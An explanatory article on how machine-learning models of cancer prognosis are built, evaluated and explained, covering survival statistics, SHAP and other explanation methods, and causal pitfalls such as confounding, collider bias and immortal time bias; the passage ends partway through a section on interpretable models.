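# Explaining machine-learning models of cancer prognosis: what clinicians can check and how explanations mislead

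## Cancer prognosis models and what it means to explain one

A prognostic model estimates the chance or timing of a future outcome, such as death or recurrence, in a patient who already has the disease. In oncology the inputs may be age, tumour size and grade, the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer, blood results, gene activity or scans. The output is a probability over a stated period, or a score that ranks patients by risk. Statisticians have built such models with regression for decades, and researchers now also build them with machine learning. O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, found 196 studies up to February 2023, about three quarters of them from 2020 onwards.

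A machine-learning model can contain thousands of branching rules or weights, more than anyone can follow. Researchers therefore often publish the model with an explanation, typically a chart of the inputs that raised or lowered its estimate. How much a clinician can learn from that chart depends on what the model calculates and how the explanation was checked.

### What oncologists use a prognosis for

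The best-established use of prognosis models is choosing adjuvant therapy, which is treatment after surgery against cancer cells that the operation may have left behind. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a fifth lowers a ten-year risk of 20% by four percentage points but a risk of 4% by less than one, with the same side effects.

PREDICT Breast, an online tool launched in 2010, supports this kind of decision. The clinician enters details of the patient and the tumour, and PREDICT shows how different treatments are likely to affect survival up to 15 years after diagnosis. Anglia Ruskin University (ARU) reports in *New model could reduce reliance on chemotherapy* that over 40,000 clinicians worldwide use the tool. Australian guidance, in *Systemic therapy planning considerations*, advises doctors to consider it but warns that it is less accurate in some women and has not been validated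 in men or in Australian patients. Such models also become outdated. The developers fitted an earlier version to women diagnosed in 1999–2003, and survival has improved considerably since then, so *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms of radiotherapy* uses data from English patients diagnosed in 2000–17.

Prognosis also affects follow-up and end-of-life care. A patient at high risk of recurrence may need earlier or more frequent scans, and an estimate that a patient has months to live can prompt a conversation about palliative care.

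A diagnostic model estimates whether the patient has the disease now, and a biopsy can often settle the answer within days. A prognostic model may need ten years of follow-up before anyone knows how good it was. A model of treatment benefit is harder still to check, because it estimates the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, and only one of those outcomes happens. High risk does not imply high benefit. *Explainable vs. interpretable artificial intelligence frameworks in oncology*, a commentary, points out that a high-risk patient may respond poorly to a treatment while a lower-risk patient responds well.

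### Survival data and the models built on them

Prognostic data are subject to censoring, which means that follow-up ends for some patients before the event happens. Researchers know only that those patients were free of the event up to a certain time. In a group of ten patients, for example, one might die in year 1, two move away in year 2, and one die in year 3. Counting the two who moved as survivors gives 80% survival at three years, and deleting them gives 75%. The standard Kaplan–Meier method counts them for as long as they were observed. Nine of the ten patients survive year 1, and six of the seven still under observation survive year 3, so the estimated three-year survival is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

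Two functions describe such data. Writing T for the time of the event, the survival probability is the chance of still being free of it at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among patients who have not yet had it:

h(t) = limit, as Δt shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt

A high hazard makes the survival curve fall steeply. The Cox model, the usual regression for survival data, assumes that every patient's hazard is a shared baseline hazard h₀(t) multiplied by a number that depends on the patient's inputs x₁ to xₚ:

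h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ)

If the coefficient b for "cancer in the lymph nodes" is 0.7, node-positive patients have about 2.01 times the hazard of otherwise identical node-negative patients (exp(0.7)). A patient's survival probability is the baseline survival raised to the power of that multiplier. If baseline survival at ten years is 90%, the node-positive patient's is 0.90 to the power 2.01, or 81%.

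The Cox model's main restriction is that the multiplier stays the same over time. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, simulated 3,000 patients on a treatment that protects at first and harms later, as an effective but very invasive therapy might. Their Cox model missed the reversal, but a random survival forest reproduced it. Statisticians can add time-varying terms to a Cox model, but someone has to suspect the pattern first. The ordinary Cox model also breaks down when inputs outnumber events, as they usually do with gene data, unless the modeller adds a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

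A random survival forest grows many decision trees on random resamples of the patients, splits each branch on whichever of a few randomly drawn inputs best separates the survival curves, and averages the trees' predictions. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones; XGBoost is the boosting program oncology papers mention most. A survival neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. In DeepSurv, a popular design, the network's output replaces the sum b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ in the Cox formula.

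### Measuring how good the predictions are

Three measures are common in the literature, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The table shows a model's estimates of the risk of death within five years for six invented patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | died in year 1 |
| B | 30% | died in year 3 |
| C | 50% | died in year 4 |
| D | 40% | left the study in year 2, alive |
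| E | 35% | alive at 5 years |
| F | 10% | alive at 5 years |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of risk. A pair is comparable when we know who died first. Ten of the fifteen pairs here are comparable; D, for example, can be compared only with A. The model orders eight of the ten correctly. It gets B and C wrong, and B and E, because B died first but had the lower predicted risk. The C-index is therefore 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

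The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. It ignores the order of deaths. Leaving out D, whose state at five years nobody knows, there are six pairs of one dead and one living patient, and the model ranks five correctly: 0.83. (Better methods reweight the data for patients like D.)

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. The average prediction for the five patients with known outcomes is 41%, but three of the five, or 60%, died. Five patients are far too few to judge calibration. Halving every prediction in the table would leave the C-index and the AUC unchanged, since the order would stay the same, but every patient would receive a misleadingly low risk.

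The commentary on explainable and interpretable frameworks describes a real example, a model from Seoul National University Hospital that predicts whether a man has prostate cancer and so needs a biopsy. Its AUC was an excellent 0.945, but its calibration plot, read by eye, suggests that it underestimated the risk by as much as 25%, which its developers did not discuss. They did publish an explanation of the model, but an account of which inputs raised a patient's estimate doesn't show that the estimate is too low.

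Prognosis rarely yields AUCs that high. In the meta-analysis *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024), AUCs in six studies ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. The pooled AUC was 0.70 for machine learning and 0.62 for logistic regression, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, O'Donnell and colleagues report that machine learning predicted better in almost all cancer types, though only 39 of their 196 studies allowed a comparison.

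### Kinds of explanation

A directly interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read and repeat, such as a points score, a small Cox model or a short decision tree. The model itself serves as the explanation. A post hoc explanation is a summary of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It is usually the only kind of explanation available for a random forest or a neural network.

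The post hoc method an oncologist is most likely to meet is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. LIME, an older, related method, fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around one patient. Methods for images, such as Grad-CAM, draw a heatmap over the regions that influenced a neural network's prediction. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) found that 305 of 371 radiology studies used only post hoc methods, while 21 used only directly interpretable models.

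Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one patient's prediction, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour over all patients, usually as a ranking of inputs by average contribution. The two can diverge. A group at the City of Hope cancer center in California modelled survival after surgery for lung cancer that had spread to nearby lymph nodes. As the commentary recounts, radiotherapy came last in the global SHAP ranking, although the same analysis linked it to longer survival in patients with many affected nodes. A doctor who saw only the ranking would have concluded that the model made almost nothing of radiotherapy. (Whether radiotherapy caused the longer survival is another matter, and no SHAP chart can settle it.)

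The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what a clinician expects, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation showing that a model relies on the hospital's name is implausible, but if it is faithful, it is very useful to a reviewer. A chart that ranks tumour size and node count highest would look right to oncologists even if the explanation method had misdescribed the model.

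Agreement between two explanation methods also doesn't prove that they describe the model accurately. *Utilization of model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence frameworks in oncology* (Ladbury, Zarinshenas and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer study in which SHAP and LIME agreed in 95.4% of patient-level comparisons. That is somewhat reassuring, but both methods approximate the model by feeding it altered inputs, so they could make the same errors.

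### Four ways to check an explanation

1. Repeat the calculation. Given the coefficients and the baseline survival, anyone can redo the 81% above on a pocket calculator and see exactly how the model reached it. The coefficients may still be wrong for the patients of a particular hospital. SHAP numbers add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and an average one, but adding them up does not rerun the forest that produced the prediction.

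2. Compare a stated effect with outside evidence. If the explanation has more positive nodes raising the risk, trials and staging systems agree. This tests plausibility, and it can mislead in both directions. In a prostate cancer model that Ladbury and colleagues discuss, patients with high-grade tumours and very low PSA (a blood marker that usually rises with the disease) had worse predicted survival than those with intermediate PSA. A clinician might well have taken that for a fault. The researchers replicated their results with conventional regression, which suggests that the pattern was in the data and not an artefact of the method.

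3. Observe the named feature independently. When a model reports that a lung nodule has an irregular margin, a radiologist can look at the scan and agree or disagree. The radiologist thereby confirms that the feature is there, which is a separate matter from whether the model used it. Some of the imaging networks in Fotopoulos's review build their estimate out of named features like this one, and for those the check reaches further into the calculation.

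4. Change or remove an input and see what the model does. One can hold a patient's other values fixed, move the node count from zero to ten and plot the predicted survival at each step, which Langbein and colleagues call an individual conditional expectation curve. This measures reliance: the extent to which a model's output changes, or its accuracy falls, when the information in an input is altered or removed. It has its own traps. Some altered patients could not exist (a tiny tumour with a late-stage code), and taking out one input may do little if another carries the same information.

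Only repeating the calculation and changing an input involve the model itself. If faulty software produced an explanation unrelated to the model, the explanation might still pass the other two checks.

### How common SHAP has become, and what authors claim for it

Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction*, found that SHAP was the most common method. Of 30 studies, 13 used it, nine of them to explain an XGBoost model. Researchers pair the two largely for convenience, because SHAP has a fast algorithm for tree models. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, also find that tree models with SHAP dominate recent work on health records. Imaging studies are more mixed. Fotopoulos counted SHAP in 50 of 139 CT studies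 and Grad-CAM in 29, but in 46 mammography studies, SHAP appeared in only 3 and Grad-CAM in 19.

All ten prognosis studies in the review by Ladbury and colleagues used SHAP, but this is weaker evidence of SHAP's popularity than it seems, because they searched for "SHAP" and "LIME" by name and included only those two methods. The other reviews also searched for papers about explanation, so they show how common SHAP is among explained models but not how many cancer models come with any explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* (2025) started instead from prediction studies, and only 3 of the 21 explicitly applied an explanation method.

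The claims made for SHAP go well beyond what it computes. Ladbury and colleagues list "overall confidence in the models" and the discovery of thresholds for treatment among its benefits, though they also warn that most of the studies lacked external validation. *Compare the prognosis of pancreatic cancer patients with different treatment modalities* (2025) moves within one sentence from the impact of features on predictions to "their role in different outcomes", which is a claim about the disease. Ghasemi and colleagues quote a breast cancer study that went further and inferred from SHAP that raising certain immune cell fractions in the tumour could improve survival by up to 18%, although the analysis did not involve raising them in any patient.

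Other papers treat plausibility as proof. *Proposed Comprehensive Methodology Integrated with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerns breast cancer detection, says clinicians can rely on forecasts when the explanations "align with their thinking". *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) says a diagnostic study used SHAP to verify that medically sensible variables, such as menopausal status and tumour size, drove the model's decisions. Ranking sensible variables highest shows that the explanation agrees with outside evidence. To verify that those variables drove the decisions, someone would have to change them and see whether the model's output changes.

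Few teams report doing so. Of the 371 imaging studies in Fotopoulos's review, 193 reported some validation of the explanation, most often by asking doctors whether it looked reasonable. Ten used quantitative metrics, and most of those metrics measured the model's predictions rather than the explanation.

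## Choosing the question: what the model uses, what predicts the outcome and what causes it

Suppose a model of survival in advanced cancer ranks "referred to a hospice" above every other input. The ranking may be accurate, meaning that changing this entry from no to yes shifts the model's estimate more than changing any other input. The entry also helps predict survival, because doctors refer patients they expect to die soon, but cancelling the referral would not prolong anyone's life.

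There are three separate questions about an input: whether the model uses it, whether it carries information about the outcome, and whether altering it would change the outcome. People often read a chart of important inputs as an answer to all three. The model uses the hospice referral, and the referral carries information about the outcome, but altering it would not change the outcome.

### The evidence each question needs

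A researcher can find out what a model uses by altering or removing its inputs, which takes only the model and some patients' data.

Whether an input carries information about the outcome is a question about patients, not about one model. The usual test is to train the model with and without the input and compare the two versions in new patients. The result depends on which other inputs the model has. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, predicted the time from surgery to recurrence or death. They had two measures of spread to the lymph nodes: the usual staging category and the share of examined nodes that contained cancer. SHAP gave the two similar importance, but dropping either one and retraining the model did not significantly change its accuracy, because both carry largely the same information. A model can also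 predict better by using an input that is itself unrelated to the outcome (a suppressor variable) to cancel noise in another input.

It is much harder to establish whether changing an input would change the outcome. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. Without one, researchers can use existing records to imitate the trial they would have liked to run, fixing in advance who is eligible, which treatments they compare and when follow-up starts. *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer* compares one such imitation with two real trials. The records and the trials both favoured adding the drug to chemotherapy, but they differed on the size of the survival benefit. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, survival results from registry data disagreed with those of about a third of the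 trials that the researchers tried to replicate, even after statistical adjustment. These analyses were at least designed to estimate the effect of a treatment, whereas a SHAP chart of a prognostic model is not.

### A simulation in which the causes are known

With real patients, nobody knows all the true causes, so it is hard to say how far a chart departs from them. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare: to Explain, to Predict, or to Describe?*, avoided this problem by simulating patients and setting every cause themselves. Their example is the diagnosis of kidney disease, but the results also apply to cancer prognosis because they depend on how the variables cause one another, whatever the disease.

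In the simulation, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure, older age and diabetes each cause kidney disease. Age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription as inputs. They left diabetes out, as if nobody had recorded it. On 100,000 further simulated patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated.

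They then calculated SHAP values, measured against the average prediction for 5,000 randomly chosen patients from the training data.

| Input | Role in the simulation | Place in the SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure | last |
| Hypertension | causes kidney disease directly | well above smoking |
| Age | raises the risk | older age lowers the prediction |
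| Insulin | has no effect on kidney disease | first |

Smoking ranks last because, in this example, it harms the kidneys only through an intermediate, hypertension. Adding smoking status to a model that already includes blood pressure therefore improves its predictions very little. Persuading people to give up smoking would still prevent kidney disease. The same could easily happen in oncology. A late diagnosis can lead to a patient's death by giving the tumour time to spread, but a model that includes tumour stage may give the delay almost no weight.

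Age has the wrong sign because being in hospital is a collider, which is a variable that two others both cause, here age and kidney disease. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Half of everyone with the disease goes into hospital. Among people without it, 2% of the young and 20% of the old go in for other reasons. The hospital then has 44 younger patients, 25 of whom (57%) have kidney disease, and 230 older patients, 50 of whom (22%) have it. Age doubles the risk in the population, but older patients in the hospital have a lower risk than younger ones.

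Insulin ranks first because diabetes is a confounder, a common cause of the input (the insulin prescription) and the outcome (kidney disease). Diabetes is not one of the model's inputs, so the model uses the prescription as a stand-in. If the researchers had included diabetes, insulin would probably have lost its importance. A doctor who took the chart as advice and stopped the insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make the patient worse.

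The simulation gives no sign that SHAP misdescribed the model, which did rely heavily on insulin and did give lower estimates for older age. Carriero and colleagues use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing data, predicting outcomes and explaining causes. By that distinction, most "explanations" of prediction models are descriptions. The researchers built the data to contain these patterns, so the simulation shows that an accurate model can have them but not how often real models do. They could account for every oddity because the model had four inputs and the causes were known, but nobody could do the same for a model with hundreds of inputs from hospital records.

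The age result also shows a limit of checking a model by whether its chart looks medically sensible. A clinician who rejected this model for getting age backwards would reject one that worked well in the hospital. It would still be right to ask why the sign is reversed, because the reason determines where the model can be used. In a general practice, where most people are not ill enough for hospital, its treatment of age would be wrong.

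### Reading every coefficient as a causal effect

The problem remains even with a model that a person can read. Reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect is a mistake that epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers usually print the coefficients. Carriero and colleagues explain that the assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in the model.

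In the kidney example, a researcher estimating the full effect of smoking must leave hypertension out of the regression, because adjusting for it removes the harm that smoking does through hypertension. To estimate the effect of hypertension, she must include it. The same regression therefore can't estimate both effects, even though both coefficients appear in the same column of its output.

Chen and colleagues fitted a Cox model alongside their machine-learning models. Some breast tumours are oestrogen-receptor (ER) positive, which means that oestrogen can help them grow, and doctors treat them with endocrine therapy, which blocks the hormone. When ER status was considered alone, ER-positive disease had a hazard ratio of 0.70, meaning a 30% lower rate of recurrence or death at any given moment than ER-negative disease. After adjustment for endocrine therapy and other variables, the ratio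 was 2.31, so ER-positive disease appeared more than twice as dangerous.

The two figures, 0.70 and 2.31, compare different groups, and neither is "the effect" of ER status. The first compares ER-positive patients, most of whom had endocrine therapy, with ER-negative patients, most of whom did not. The second compares ER-positive and ER-negative patients with the same treatment status. In the training data, 576 of 861 patients had ER-positive tumours and 541 had endocrine therapy, and these were probably almost all the same patients. If so, the adjusted figure depends heavily on a small and unusual set of patients, such as women with ER-positive tumours who did not have the standard endocrine therapy.

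### Treatments among the top inputs

Charts that rank treatments are the most tempting to read causally, because doctors can change a treatment. Chen and colleagues built their model from 1,231 patients at one Chinese hospital and tested it on 304 from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American database. Tumour size category came first in the SHAP ranking, followed by endocrine therapy, the two lymph node measures, Ki-67 (a marker of how fast cells are dividing) and chemotherapy. Trials have shown that endocrine therapy prevents recurrences in ER-positive disease, and the chart adds nothing to that evidence.

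Confounding by indication can make a treatment look harmful. Doctors choose treatments partly based on a patient's outlook, so treated and untreated patients would have fared differently even without the treatment. In Chen's study, patients who had radiotherapy had a hazard 1.49 times that of patients who did not. After adjustment for tumour stage and other variables, the ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.25, so the apparent harm disappeared. Radiotherapy probably looked harmful because doctors gave it more often to women with advanced tumours.

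Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Sensible Introduction of MR-Guided Radiotherapy*, which argues for randomised trials of a new radiotherapy technique, points out that patients who get innovative treatments are usually fitter, better educated and better informed than those who don't. Researchers can adjust for tumour stage because it is in the record, but fitness and education are hard to measure, so some of the difference between the groups always remains after adjustment.

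The other reason is immortal time, the period a patient has to survive before treatment starts in order to count as treated. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* describes the classic error in cancer research as comparing survival from diagnosis between patients who later had a treatment and those who didn't. Anyone who dies while waiting for the treatment counts as untreated. In a hypothetical group of 100 newly diagnosed patients, a useless treatment starts three months after diagnosis, and 10 patients die before then. Half of the 90 survivors have the treatment, and 9 die in each group of 45 over the rest of the year. When survival is counted from diagnosis, 9 of 45 treated patients died (20%) compared with 19 of 55 untreated patients (35%), so the useless treatment appears to have prevented more than two in five deaths.

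Chen and colleagues started follow-up at surgery but used the treatments that patients actually received afterwards, so this bias could affect their study. The effect is probably modest, since most breast cancer recurrences happen after treatment has started. It could be very large in *Survival prediction in colorectal cancer liver metastases using machine learning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). That study followed 861 patients at a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine, 803 of whom died, and included the amount of herbal medicine each patient took as an input. Herbal dose came first in the SHAP rankings for survival at 36 and 60 months, ahead of tumour stage. Median survival in the highest of three dose groups was about 2.5 times that in the lowest.

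Patients typically took one prescription a day. Someone who died after two months could have taken only about 60, which would have kept them in the lowest group, which ended at 90. Li and colleagues call the measure an annual average, but it may be a total, because 23 patients exceeded 450, more than the number of days in a year. Even a true annual average would be suspect, because people close to death often become too ill to keep taking medicine. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* lists questions for detecting immortal time, including whether researchers determined treatment status after follow-up had started. Li and colleagues must have done so, unless the dose was already complete on the first day of follow-up.

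Chen and colleagues state several times that a treatment's importance in their model is not evidence of a causal effect, and they warn against using their risk score to recommend more or less treatment, although their introduction suggests that risk assessment can guide individual treatment plans. Li and colleagues, by contrast, conclude in their abstract that the study "provides quantitative evidence supporting" traditional Chinese medicine's "potential survival benefit". They add only in the limitations that SHAP importance reflects associations and not causal effects. They also present the agreement between SHAP and the survival curves as a form of verification, but both analyses use the same patients and the same dose variable, so they would agree whatever the reason for the association.

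### When ordering the test predicts death

A less obvious non-causal input in hospital records is the presence of a test result. Someone decided to order each blood test, and that decision reflects how ill the patient looked. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest.

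Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much such care-process variables predict. They checked whether the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year showed them alive three years after that year ended. After adjusting for age, sex and race, merely having the test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests (86%). Most of these were associated with higher odds of death, but 22 were associated with lower odds, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

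The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. Of the 174 tests for which either the result or the timing helped predict survival, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%). Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

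Timing was also a better predictor than the result for the tumour markers CEA, CA19-9, CA15-3 and PSA, but the result was better for CA125. These figures come from all the hospitals' patients, not just those with cancer, so they may not hold in an oncology clinic. The researchers deliberately kept each model simple, using one test and no diagnoses or drugs. The hour of a blood test might add less to a fuller model.

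Moving a blood test from 4 am to 4 pm would not save any patients. Someone reading a chart may miss the influence of the care process when a feature has a biological name. XGBoost can use the fact that a value is missing, so the importance of "CEA" may partly reflect a doctor's decision to measure it. Test results can also introduce immortal time bias. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* gives the example of patients who wait for a genomic test after diagnosis, where anyone with a result on file must have lived long enough to get one.

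### "Had the dose been higher"

Some explanation methods produce statements that sound causal. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a patient's inputs that would move the model's prediction to a chosen target. Langbein and colleagues describe a version for survival models, by Kovalev and colleagues, which searches for altered inputs c that minimise

max(0, r − (E(c) − E(x))) + C × ‖c − x‖

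where x is the patient's actual inputs, E is the predicted mean survival time, r is the gain in survival that the user asks for, ‖c − x‖ is the distance between the altered and actual inputs, and C sets how heavily the method penalises large changes. If the model predicts 40 months and the user asks for 12 more, the first term reaches zero once the altered patient's prediction is 52 months. The second term keeps that altered patient as similar as possible to the real one.

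The method is meant to produce an explanation, for example that the treatment failed because the dose was only one tablet and that the predicted time would have been long enough with three. This correctly reports how the model's prediction changes with the dose, but nothing in the calculation supports the claim that the low dose made this patient's treatment fail. In the training data, the people who took three tablets may have been the ones strong enough to tolerate them. Langbein and colleagues call the causal reading "highly questionable" and add that the method does not check whether a patient with the altered values could plausibly exist.

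In the simple risk score that Chen and colleagues derived from their model, chemotherapy has a coefficient of −0.961, so switching it from no to yes multiplies the predicted hazard by exp(−0.961), or 0.38. The statement "With chemotherapy, her hazard would have been 62% lower" is therefore true of the score for every patient, however small her tumour. But when the same researchers looked at chemotherapy on its own, the hazard ratio was 0.72, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no difference. A patient deciding about chemotherapy shouldn't rely on either number.

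Li and colleagues have put their 60-month model online as a calculator, with the herbal dose among its inputs. Anyone can raise the dose and see the prediction change, but a patient in the clinic has not yet taken the doses that the calculator requires.

Researchers can build models that estimate how a specific treatment would change a patient's outcome. Carriero and colleagues note that a causal interpretation of the treatment in such a model does not extend to the other inputs. Methods meant to give causal explanations for all the inputs need a diagram of how all the relevant variables affect one another, which is rarely available in medicine. A tool such as PREDICT, which shows a woman her estimated survival with and without chemotherapy, needs causal evidence for that difference, however well it predicts survival.

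### When a non-causal association is good enough

A model can predict an outcome without identifying its causes. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed age association could be worth keeping in a model for use in similar hospitals. Insulin use is a good sign of diabetes when the diagnosis is missing from the record. Agniel and colleagues make a similar case for the 4 am blood test, which reflects a doctor's experience and intuition that may appear nowhere else in the record. A well-calibrated estimate can be enough for planning scans or starting a conversation about palliative care.

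This reply holds only if the association lasts. An association that comes from working habits can vanish when a hospital changes its blood-test schedule, although causal links can also weaken from place to place. Agniel and colleagues accept that a model built on their timing data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. The inputs must also be available when the doctor needs the prediction. Chen's model had a respectable C-index of 0.750 in the external patients, although the confidence interval was wide (0.654 to 0.843). But it uses treatments that patients received after surgery, so a doctor using it on the day of surgery would have to guess those treatments.

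The predictive claim also needs its own evidence. Li and colleagues tested their model on 196 patients treated in 2024 and reported AUCs of 0.840 for survival at 36 months and 0.904 at 60 months. Their paper appeared in June 2026, less than 30 months after the start of 2024, so they could not have followed any patient for 36 months after treatment that year. If they measured survival from an earlier diagnosis instead, patients had to survive until 2024 to be included in the test, which reintroduces immortal time bias.

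## Using a model whose calculation a clinician can follow

A directly interpretable model lets a clinician look for numbers that make no medical sense. Cox models, points scores, short decision trees and generalised additive models each let her check different things on paper, and each becomes impractical to read once it is large enough.

### A Cox model worked by hand

Take a hypothetical Cox model of survival after cancer surgery. Its inputs are whether the tumour is T4 (the most advanced category of local growth), whether the lymph nodes are N2 (more extensive spread to nearby nodes) and age:

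log hazard ratio = 0.5 (if T4) + 0.8 (if N2) + 0.02 × (age − 65)

The baseline patient is 65, has neither T4 nor N2 disease, and has a five-year survival of 90%. A patient aged 75 with T4 N2 disease scores 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.5. Her hazard is exp(1.5) = 4.48 times the baseline, so her predicted five-year survival is 0.90^4.48, or about 62%.

The table shows how various faults would affect this patient.

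| Fault | Prediction for this patient | Can a clinician find it in the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | – |
| N2 coefficient is −0.8 instead of 0.8 | 91% | Yes, because spread to the nodes appears to protect her |
| Software counts her ten years over 65 as 120 months | 1% | Yes, by redoing the sum |
| Coefficient of 0.02 applied per decade of age | 67% | Yes, but the prediction itself looks reasonable |
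| Baseline comes from unusually fit patients | 62%, when the truth is 37% | No |

If the formula applies 0.02 per decade, each additional ten years of age raises the hazard by only 2%, which is far too little for most cancers. A clinician would notice this if she worked out the effect of age separately, but probably not if she saw only the 67%.

She can also question the shape of the age effect. The formula gives a 35-year-old about half the hazard of a 65-year-old. In breast cancer that would be wrong, because the youngest and oldest women tend to have a worse prognosis than those in between, a pattern that no straight line can fit.

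A clinician can't see the last fault by following the calculation. Suppose the developers' hospital operated only on unusually fit patients, and baseline survival at another hospital is 80%. Every coefficient could be right, but this patient's true chance of surviving five years there would be 0.80 to the power 4.48, or 37%. Finding the error requires comparing the model's predictions with outcomes at that hospital.

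Published hazard ratios do contain oddities that a clinician can see. *Explainable AI–based prognostication of patients with resectable colorectal liver metastases* (Kumar, Drejian and colleagues, 2026) studied patients having surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among the 245 patients in the training data, those with two liver tumours had 1.75 times the hazard of those with one, but those with three or more had only 1.22 times. It would be strange if a third tumour made a patient safer. The confidence interval for three or more runs from 0.72 to 2.07, so the lower figure may be due to chance. Surgeons may also operate on patients with many tumours only when their outlook is otherwise good.

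The arithmetic of a Cox model stays easy as the formula gets longer, but the coefficients become harder to judge. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Interactions, which let the effect of one input depend on another, make the coefficients even harder to judge. If the effect of a drug varies with age, kidney function and frailty, a reader has to combine several coefficients to learn how the drug changes a patient's prediction.

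### Points scores, nomograms and short trees

A points score replaces the coefficients with whole numbers. If one point stands for 0.1 on the log-hazard scale, T4 is worth 5 points, N2 is worth 8, and each five years of age over 65 adds 1 point. The patient above has 15 points, and a printed table converts 15 points to 62%.

Coarser points are easier to remember but less accurate. If one point stands for a coefficient of 0.5, N2 is worth 1.6 points, which rounds up to 2. A 65-year-old with N2 disease and no T4 tumour then has a predicted survival of 75% instead of 79%. A reader can check this rounding only if the developers publish the original coefficients.

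A nomogram is the same sum drawn as a set of rulers, one for each input. The clinician finds the patient's value on each ruler, reads off the points, adds them up and finds the total on a final ruler marked with survival probabilities. The input that can change the prediction most has the longest ruler, so a clinician can easily see if an input has an implausibly large effect.

Data-entry errors are a reason to keep these models small. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. With only three inputs, about 3% would.

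A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to assign each patient to a final group, and bases its prediction on the survival of past patients in that group. A clinician can follow the path for any patient and check how many people were in the final group and how many of them died. The number of groups can double with each further question, so three questions in a row give up to 8 groups and ten give up to 1,024. With 245 patients, 8 groups would have about 30 people each, already few for estimating survival, and most of the 1,024 groups would be empty. Predictions can also change abruptly at a cutoff. If one question is whether the patient is over 70, two patients aged 70 and 71 can get very different predictions.

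A very short set of rules can predict well. Rudin describes a model with three if-then rules that use only age and number of past crimes, and reports that it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

### One curve per input, and the asthma rule

A generalised additive model gives each input a curve instead of a single coefficient. For the risk of death it can take the form:

log odds of death = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

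Each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data, and b₀ sets the average risk. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression. To check a prediction, a clinician reads the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights to b₀ and converts the total to a probability. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and raising it by 1 brings the risk to about 23%. The curves also show bends, dips and jumps that a single coefficient cannot represent.

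The best-known argument for curves of this kind comes from research on pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But another team on the project had trained a system that produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

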